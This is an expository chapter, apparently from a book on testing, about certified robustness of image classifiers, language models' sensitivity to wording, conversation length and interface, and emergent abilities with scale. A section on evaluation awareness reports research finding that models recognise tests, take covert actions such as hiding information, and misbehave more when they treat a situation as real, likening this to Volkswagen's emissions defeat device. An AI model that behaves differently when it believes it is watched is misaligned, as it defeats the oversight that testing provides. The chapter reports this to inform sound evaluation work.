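Attacks can only show that a network fails. To show that it doesn't, one needs an upper limit on steepness that holds for certain, which for the bracket had to come from the physics of the material. Randomized smoothing gets the limit by construction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put it in its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works with any classifier, of any size, because it uses only the classifier's answers:

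1. Take the input picture and make many copies, for example 100,000.
2. Add random noise to every number in every copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and count the answers.
4. Give the most common answer as the answer for the picture.
5. From the count, calculate a value p such that, with high confidence, the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes if there were infinitely many copies.

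For a vote between two classes, the answer then provably stays the same within this distance of the picture:

certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With more than two classes, the formula is still safe whenever p is above one half, because the other classes can be treated as a single rival.

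The proof uses the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after the picture is moved. After a small move the two clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. The classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, moving the picture a distance s lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), and every other classifier keeps at least that share. With σ = 0.5 and a starting share of 99%, at least about 91% of the votes remain after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1.0. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a move of 1.16.

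This is the same calculation as for the bracket, with a known limit on the slope. On the Φ⁻¹ scale the vote can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, so L is 2. Dividing the margin of 2.33 by 2 gives a distance of 1.16. The calculation requires no assumptions about the network's layers.

The confidence calculation in step 5 resembles the one for crack inspections, where 29 finds out of 29 gave 95% confidence in a 90% detection rate. It also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies vote the same way, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ also increases the radius, but the classifier then has to train on noisier pictures and gets more of them wrong. At σ = 0.5, the noise is already half the full range of brightness.

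Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures as correct within a radius of 0.5. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by first cleaning each noisy copy with a separate network trained to remove noise. Smoothed classifiers don't appear in the RobustBench tables because their votes are random, although Croce and colleagues name the method of Cohen and colleagues as one that gives real guarantees. The CIFAR-10 table does include a network from 2020 with a different kind of proof, based on limits calculated layer by layer. The proof covers 32.24% of test pictures, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so the proof covers nearly all the pictures that withstand the attacks. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

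The usual certificate in 2025 and 2026 still covers only a small distance around one input, measured over pixel values. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, allows each to change by about three-quarters of one brightness step. It isn't enough to turn a single black pixel white, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues made to photographs for AlexNet had an average length of about 2.5.

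Everyday changes are much larger. Thin fog that raised every number by 0.1 would move the picture by 39 units, more than thirty times the certified radius. Turning the camera a few degrees shifts every edge in the picture and also moves it far outside the radius. Researchers have adapted smoothing to particular changes, such as rotation up to a set angle, by adding random rotations instead of random noise, but they have to choose the kind of change in advance. A certified radius around pictures of known objects also gives no guarantee for objects the network has never seen.

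A certificate also measures how stable a label is, not whether it is correct, so a picture that the network labels wrongly can have a large certified radius. However, a system can calculate a certificate for each new picture while in use, if it has the time and computing power to run the network thousands of times each time. It could then refer pictures with a small radius to a person. Test-based qualification has no equivalent, because a bracket tested to failure can't be used afterwards.

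### Does nature search for the worst case?

Nobody is trying to fool a camera that sorts apples. Dust, sensor noise and changes in the light don't depend on the slope of the loss, and the chance that random changes of one brightness step line up with 150,528 weights is effectively zero. On this view, adversarial inputs are a matter for security specialists, and an engineer who makes the classifier robust to them gives up accuracy to protect against something that won't happen.

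The objection is right for changes as small as one brightness step, and it has some support from tests on realistic damage. Croce and colleagues ran four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. One explanation, from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, is that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore fine detail, where small changes do most damage, and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

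Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, however. Over a standard range of corruptions that includes noise, blur and weather, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 73.46% of images correctly and one adversarially trained network 82.82%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scores 36.09%, against 39.48% for an ordinary one of a different design. Methods aimed directly at corruptions do better than ordinary or adversarial training, reaching 92.78% on CIFAR-10.

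Ford and colleagues (2019) replied to the objection in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They pointed out that classifiers make mistakes under heavy random noise at measurable rates, and that these mistakes already imply adversarial inputs nearby. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, with noise of standard deviation σ. A theorem about bell curves in high dimensions guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundaries. The noise has moved each copy about 388σ from the original picture, so for these copies the nearest error is over a hundred times closer than the original.

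The figure of 2.33 is the same Φ⁻¹(0.99) as in the certified radius, and a flat boundary is again the extreme case, here because it keeps errors as far away as possible. Lowering the error rate moves errors away only slowly. At one error in a million noisy copies, half of the copies are still within 4.75σ of an error. Ford and colleagues measured real image classifiers and found the nearest errors at about the distance expected from a flat boundary with the same error rate. The nearby errors that attackers find are therefore largely the edge of a region of ordinary mistakes, and explaining them doesn't require strange pockets that only an attacker could reach.

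Tiny random noise reveals no errors, but a tester can count the errors under heavy random noise and get a fair estimate of the distance to the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues recommended this as a check on new defences. If a defence is supposed to push errors farther away but the network makes as many mistakes in noise as before, the defence has probably only made errors harder for the attack to find. The estimate applies only to the kind of noise tested, however, and the fog results show that a network can improve on one kind of change while getting worse on another.

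The objection also leaves out the fact that natural changes, unlike random noise, affect many pixels together. If 51% of the weights in the earlier weighted sum are positive and 49% negative, overexposing the picture by one step raises every number at once and moves the sum by about 0.12. That is eight times the typical random shift, but a fiftieth of the worst case. Ten steps of overexposure move the sum by 1.2, enough to change the answer in the earlier example. This change can happen without anyone searching for it, and coin-toss noise would not have revealed it. Testers can find it by varying the exposure, but only if they think of exposure as a variable. The engineers of the jet-engine hub had the same difficulty with hold time.

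When someone is trying to fool a classifier, the worst case is the right thing to test. People who send spam, disguise malicious software or upload banned pictures have a motive to look for inputs that get through. They can usually try many times, and they can practise on their own network because inputs that fool one network often fool another. But they don't have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a banned picture to pass a filter can crop it, tilt it or draw over it, and robust accuracy at 8/255, which covers only small changes to each pixel, is a poor guide to how often that works.

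A search can also be dangerous when nobody is attacking the network. Suppose a company trains a network to predict a bracket's strength from its shape, then has a program try millions of shapes and keep the one with the highest predicted strength. The program follows the slope of the network's output, as an attacker would, and tends to end up at shapes where the prediction is too high. Shell designers met a similar problem when they optimised designs in calculations that assumed a perfect cylinder. In both cases, predictions can match tests well for a random sample of designs but not for the design the search picks, so that design needs its own test.

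## A language model whose answers change with wording, length and setting

An image classifier mostly fails next to a picture it passed when someone searches for the failure. Users of a language model run into failures without searching, because they reword requests, spread them over several messages and send them through different apps as a matter of course. (Some people also write prompts on purpose to defeat a model's safeguards, and they often succeed.)

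Text is discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between one with a colon after a label and one with a dash. A small change on the page can also be a large change in the model's input, which consists of tokens instead of letters. Many vocabularies have one entry for a word and another for the same word with a space in front, so adding a space between a colon and the next word can replace that word's token with a different one. The model usually treats the two alike because its training text contained both, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

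### A test matrix for context

The context of a language model is everything it receives with a request. A test matrix for it, with the interface and the random choice of tokens added, would need at least these entries:

| Variable | Some of its levels |
|---|---|
| Wording | "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan" |
| Format | colons or dashes, capitals, options marked by letters or numbers |
| Worked examples | which ones, how many, in what order |
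| Earlier turns | none, one message, or a long conversation that includes the model's own replies |
| Documents | none, uploaded files, web search results |
| Tools | which programs the model can call, how they name and format their data |
| Interface | the company's chat website, or the API, the direct connection that other software uses |
| Sampling | the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is, and the number of repeated runs |

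Suppose a tester takes ten wordings, ten formats, the 24 possible orders of four worked examples, five conversation lengths, four sets of tools and two interfaces. That makes 96,000 combinations for a single question, and each needs several runs because the same input can produce different answers. Wordings have no known worst case, as composites do in hot, wet conditions, so the tester can't reduce the number of combinations by testing only the worst one.

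A tester could also save tests by starting from one standard prompt, changing one thing at a time, and adding up the effects. This takes 50 conditions instead of 96,000, but it works only if the effect of each variable doesn't depend on the others.

### Separators and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of prompt format alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they wrote rules that generate many formats by changing separators, spaces, capitals and list numbering without changing the words. Each prompt had an instruction, one or more worked examples and a question. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

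The smallest LLaMA-2 model had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. It got 4.3% right when colons followed the labels "passage" and "answer", far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and 82.6% right without the colons. In another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. Capital letters in the labels lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 61.4% in one task and raised it from 37.2% to 44.1% in another, so a tester couldn't choose one safe style for every task.

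These are extreme cases. In a larger search over 320 formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for the largest LLaMA-2 model. The largest gaps were 56 and 88 points, respectively. The gap grows as testers try more formats, and going from 10 to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks.

Sclar and colleagues also ran what amounts to a direct test of interpolation. They built 7,200 chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether the middle format's accuracy lay between the other two. It did in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks. If the three accuracies were in random order, the figure would be 33.3%, since two of the six possible orders run steadily up or down. If the two changes in a chain had separate effects, each equally likely to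 help or hurt, it would be about 50%.

The result may partly reflect noise. Each accuracy comes from 250 questions, so it is uncertain by up to about 3 points, and most single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points. Noise of that size could change the order of three formats whose true accuracies are almost equal. But between 11% and 24% of single changes, depending on the scoring method, moved accuracy by 5 points or more, and noise explains few of the largest jumps.

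### How much of this comes from scoring

The scoring method makes a large difference to a model's test score. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest, without having the model write an answer. If the model would have begun its answer with "The correct option is", all four probabilities are small and their order may mean little. Another method marks a correct answer as wrong unless it is in a fixed form.

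Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier work blamed on the models. They gave seven models six sets of questions in twelve prompt templates and scored the answers both in the usual ways and with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ran from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve numbers with that standard deviation can differ by at most 2.3, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

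The ranking of the models also became steadier. On the mathematics questions, where ordinary scoring could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. This supports the view that crude scoring caused the instability elsewhere. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 are older than the models in this comparison, and Sclar and colleagues used both criticised scoring methods, so the largest gaps they reported probably overstate what a user would have seen.

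A model's accuracy can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. People also marked the answers to 300 of the questions in all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right in some templates and wrong in others, and on a set of graduate-level science questions that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues present 73% as high agreement, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models. It is a poor result if the aim is to infer from a passed test that the model will answer the same question correctly in other words. The changes don't show in the average because about as many answers turn right as turn wrong.

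### The same task in several messages

People often don't state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this hurts a model's performance. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving school arithmetic, and split each one into pieces. One problem is to work out how long a child needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

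They presented each task in three ways:

- the original instruction, in one message;
- all the pieces as a list, in one message;
- one piece per message, with the model replying each time. A second language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

Models given the pieces as a list in one message scored 95.1% as well as on the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. With one piece per message, the average score of the 15 models fell by 39%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, dropped from 97.4 to 68.1 on code and from 97.8 to 36.3 on tasks that require commands to other software. Each figure averages ten simulations per instruction, and the experiment used more than 200,000 conversations in total.

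The snowball problem shows how this can happen. Once melting is included, the child gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate may answer 3 hours. That answer becomes part of the context for the next reply, and the model may adjust it instead of starting again. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and relied on their own earlier wrong answers.

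Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best tenth of runs fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst tenths more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. A tester who ran each conversation once could easily have seen a good run and concluded that splitting the task did no harm.

Laban and colleagues cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, sent one piece per message, and tested two models on them. Performance dropped as soon as there were two pieces, and further cutting made little difference, so interpolating between tests of one and eight messages would give misleading estimates for the numbers in between. A test with one message is a poor guide to performance with two, although a test with two may be a fair guide to eight.

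Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces randomness, shrank the gap between good and bad runs of GPT-4o to 2.8 points on complete instructions. In split conversations the gap stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. Repeating all the facts in one last message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the complete instruction. This method is also hard to apply in real use, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

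Laban and colleagues used a simulated user, which is a limitation, but they argue that it made the task easier for the model than a real user would, because it always supplied every fact in the end and stayed on topic. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulator's errors had put the model at a disadvantage in under 2% of them.

#### Which earlier replies do the damage

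In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the task lowered scores by between 0.137 for Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The models that scored highest on complete instructions did not always have the smallest drops.

They then replayed nearly 3,000 split conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" before it wrote its final answer. This raised the score by only 0.027 on average. Wrong early answers therefore account for a fairly small part of the loss, and most of it remains when the model only has to collect its instructions from several messages. The length of the replies made almost no difference. In a smaller set of conversations, replacing the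 replies with one "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length raised it by 0.068.

The average hides some large effects. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which splitting had clearly made the result worse and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be luck, since each failed conversation got about six more attempts and a model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. To check this, Li and colleagues reran the replacements with the largest effects in 60 conversations.

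#### Medical questions and searches

Other multi-turn tests partly support this. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), models answered 238 threads of real patients' questions, and a judge scored each reply out of 100. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. The older GPT-4o lost only 8 points at first, but it started lower. This is weaker evidence than the split-task experiments, because a follow-up question may simply be harder than the first, whereas Laban and colleagues held the task fixed.

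Looking up documents doesn't remove the loss either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method tested gave worse answers on average when the question arrived in pieces, partly because searching with a fragment of a question finds different documents. A method's performance on complete questions did not predict how much its answers would worsen.

The main counter-evidence comes from *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether personal assistants can still use earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5's degradation score was 3.4%, against 11.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 43% or more for five open models. GPT-5 lost a fifth of its score with the patients' questions, so a strong model can be nearly stable under one kind of change in context but not under another.

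### Website, API and web search

Most tests use a model's API, while most people use the chat website, which may add its own instructions and filters. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two in an August 2026 audit. They sent 401 multiple-choice prompts from two public tests, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench, to the website and the API of GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for ChatGPT users who had not logged in. On each, they ran every prompt three times with web search on and three times with it off, for a total of 4,812 responses. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the three runs disagreed.

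| | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% (13.1%) | 79.1% (14.7%) | 77.8% (19.2%) | 75.9% (21.2%) |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% (6.4%) | 85.9% (12.3%) | 80.6% (12.8%) | 84.4% (8.4%) |

SafetyBench results show how changing one thing at a time can mislead. Compared with the API without search, moving to the website lowers the score by 2.6 points and turning on search lowers it by 7.9. Adding these effects predicts a score of about 78.0% for the website with search, but the measured score was 84.4%. The API scored higher than the website when search was off and lower when it was on, so no single correction for the website would be right in both settings. On BBQ the same method predicts 75.0% against a measured 75.9%, so a tester who had run only BBQ would have had no reason to doubt it.

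With three runs per prompt, the effect of the interface can be separated from ordinary randomness. On BBQ without search, two API runs disagreed 8.9% of the time and two website runs 10%, but an API run and a website run disagreed 13% of the time, so the interface adds some variation of its own. The interfaces also cited different sources, and on average only 4% of the web pages cited for a prompt appeared in both. Refusals were too rare to say much about, but three of the four prompts that were ever refused were refused in only one of three runs.

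The audit covers one model in one week through logged-out accounts, and the accuracy differences are modest. An evaluator could use any of the four settings to check whether a model is roughly 80% accurate on these questions, but not to predict what answer a particular user will receive.

### The same task, run five times

A language model can also give different results when nothing in the matrix changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each model five times on each of 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

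Results varied even with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, and that order changes with how many other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

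Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. If it succeeds in four, it scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The average over tasks remained low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish consistent failures from random ones. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first always fails the same tenth, so an operator can exclude those tasks from its operating envelope. The second fails a random tenth each day. It has a 59% chance of completing a given task five times in a row (0.9⁵), and passing a test on Monday is only moderate evidence that it will complete the same task on Tuesday.

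When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, or renamed fields and altered date formats, most agents did nearly as well as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many of them more. This may be because an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but no such warning when an instruction is reworded, even though a broken tool seems the harsher test.

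### Are newer models less sensitive?

Newer models probably vary less with format and wording. GPT-3.5 varied less than LLaMA-2, the averages of the models Hua and colleagues tested stayed nearly constant, and Rabanser and colleagues report modest improvements under rewording in the latest models. Overall reliability, which also includes consistency between runs and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Much of the gain came from better confidence estimates.

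Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so another setup could produce different results. The 2026 results for split conversations still show a clear loss, but their scoring differs from that of the 2025 results, so comparing the two can't establish a trend. In *ThReadMed-QA*, the stronger model lost more points than the weaker one, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to about 9 by the third question.

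### When the model recognises the test

A test is itself a setting, and a model may recognize it. Test prompts tend to be tidy, contain invented names and companies, and present a suspiciously convenient temptation. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

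One way to measure this awareness is to show a model records of conversations and ask whether each comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 records from 61 sources. Given one test record and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted.

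Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also count how often that text mentions a possible test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for patterns in the network's internal numbers that separate test prompts from realistic ones.

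That study mainly examined a kind of training meant to stop covert actions, such as hiding information the user would want. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The researchers also altered the model's reasoning to see how awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more common when it described the situation as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the fall after training came from the model recognising tests more often.

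Test results can be seriously misleading when a model recognises most of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate will be 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error, as with the short holds in the fatigue tests of titanium.

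Companies have begun to report the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests when they release it. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research tested early versions of the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model stated its awareness of being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because the results would have been weak evidence either way. For its card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

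### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

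Every laboratory measurement was accurate, and testing at more closely spaced speeds or temperatures on the rollers would not have revealed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The nearest equivalent for language models is to test them on requests from real use, or on the public website, as Encarnación and colleagues did.

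The comparison is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code and check which signals it used. Training can produce such a switch in a language model as a side effect, and its signals may be spread over millions of weights. Recognising a test also doesn't prove bad intent. A model that notes that a scenario looks artificial may be right, and it may be more careful for that reason alone.

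*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) describes a deliberate, harmless version of the Volkswagen case. The researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code during tests but not in real use. They found an internal pattern in the original model, before this training, that separates test prompts from real ones. They then adjusted the trained model's internal numbers along that pattern while it ran, and it wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers could confirm this only because they had planted the behaviour and knew what the model would do outside the test.

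## Capabilities that appear abruptly as models grow

Unlike the wording and length of requests, a model's size doesn't change while people use it. But developers keep releasing larger models, and an evaluator who has tested one would like to use the results to predict how the next will behave. This is extrapolation, because the next model lies outside the tested range. For the carbon-fibre tape, extrapolating past the glass transition gave a strength almost three times the measured value.

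Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights (also called parameters) or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Pre-training loss extrapolates well from small models to large ones. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical p of about 11%. As models grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have traced over more than seven powers of ten. If every ability improved as smoothly, an evaluator could test small models and calculate how larger ones would perform.

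### Arithmetic and word meanings

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects published results in which abilities appear abruptly as models grow. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On its graphs, the score stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it.

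One test asked models to add and subtract 3-digit numbers and multiply 2-digit numbers, with a couple of worked examples in each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until 68 billion, about five times as many. GPT-3 began to manage four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion weights. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the 175-billion-weight model's addition scores as 100% for two digits, 80.4% for three, 25.5% for four and 9.3% for five.

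Another graph shows results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suspected the design, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. In 2022, Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion weights and about eight times the training compute, scored above chance. An evaluator who had accepted the developers' explanation in 2020 would have wrongly expected larger models of this design to keep failing.

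Size alone does not determine when an ability appears. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Not all abilities appear abruptly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that performance on unscrambling words generally improved smoothly with size.

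### When every digit has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these jumps. A marker who accepts a sum only when every digit is right is using a harsh rule. If each of n digits is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. For five digits:

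| Chance that each digit is right | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The loss on each digit, −ln p, falls from 2.30 to 0.69, 0.22 and 0.05. Each step cuts the loss by a factor of 3 to 4.5, so the improvement is fairly steady on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for loss. The number of wrong digits also falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply.

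Tests with few questions make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 25% of the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four sizes of GPT-3 on 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition. Performance jumped abruptly with model size when they marked each answer right or wrong, but improved gradually when they counted how many changes would make the same answers correct. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on right-or-wrong marking.

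"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzes published scores from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, for models the researchers could not query. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules: exact matching, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. LaMDA's multiple-choice scores jumped, but its Brier score on the same questions, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved smoothly. The paper also produces jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a sharp enough scoring rule.

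The formula pⁿ assumes that a model's chance of getting one digit right is independent of whether it gets the others right, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. GPT-3's addition scores show one way the formula fails. If we ignore any extra carried digit, its 80.4% accuracy on three-digit sums implies that it gets each digit right 93% of the time, but its 25.5% on four-digit sums implies 71%, and its 9.3% on five-digit sums implies 62%. Multiplying probabilities therefore explains only part of the fall, because the model also gets each digit wrong more often in longer sums.

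Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but they called this an incomplete explanation because abilities also jump on classification tasks. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss improved while the scores were still flat, but the loss did not help them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring argument had fully explained emergence away.

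Loss can also fall smoothly while a model's answers change in ways any user would notice. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly with size. But the smallest models gave those answers no significant probability, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only even larger ones got both right.

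### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Later experiments found some jumps that remain under finer-grained scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and school mathematics problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

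On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the models by the probability each model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. Their results suggest that an evaluator should plot abilities against loss instead of model size. However, the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they found it by training models past it.

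#### The same size, with success or failure

Whether an ability appears also depends on chance in training. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Developers of large models usually train one model of each size because each run is expensive, so they don't see what another seed would have produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous score based on the loss.

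The share of successful seeds rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success when that share passed half. Suppose, for example, that 30% of seeds succeed at one size, 45% at twice that size and 60% at four times. A developer who trains one model of each size may well see two failures and then a success, which looks like a threshold at the largest size even though 30% of the smallest models would also succeed.

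Zhao and colleagues found something similar with real language models. They randomly reset the final layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, 80 times and retrained each copy on news with 10% exam questions mixed in. The copies with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One scored near 0% and did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion weights all scored about 25% or more. This is weaker evidence than separate training runs would give, because the copies started with the same weights in every other layer, and much of what they learned or failed to learn was the answer format.

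In one task that involved counting, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got wider, because fewer seeds succeeded. So the reasoning that lets one test of a bracket at the heaviest load cover the lighter ones isn't safe for model size either.

#### What changes inside the model

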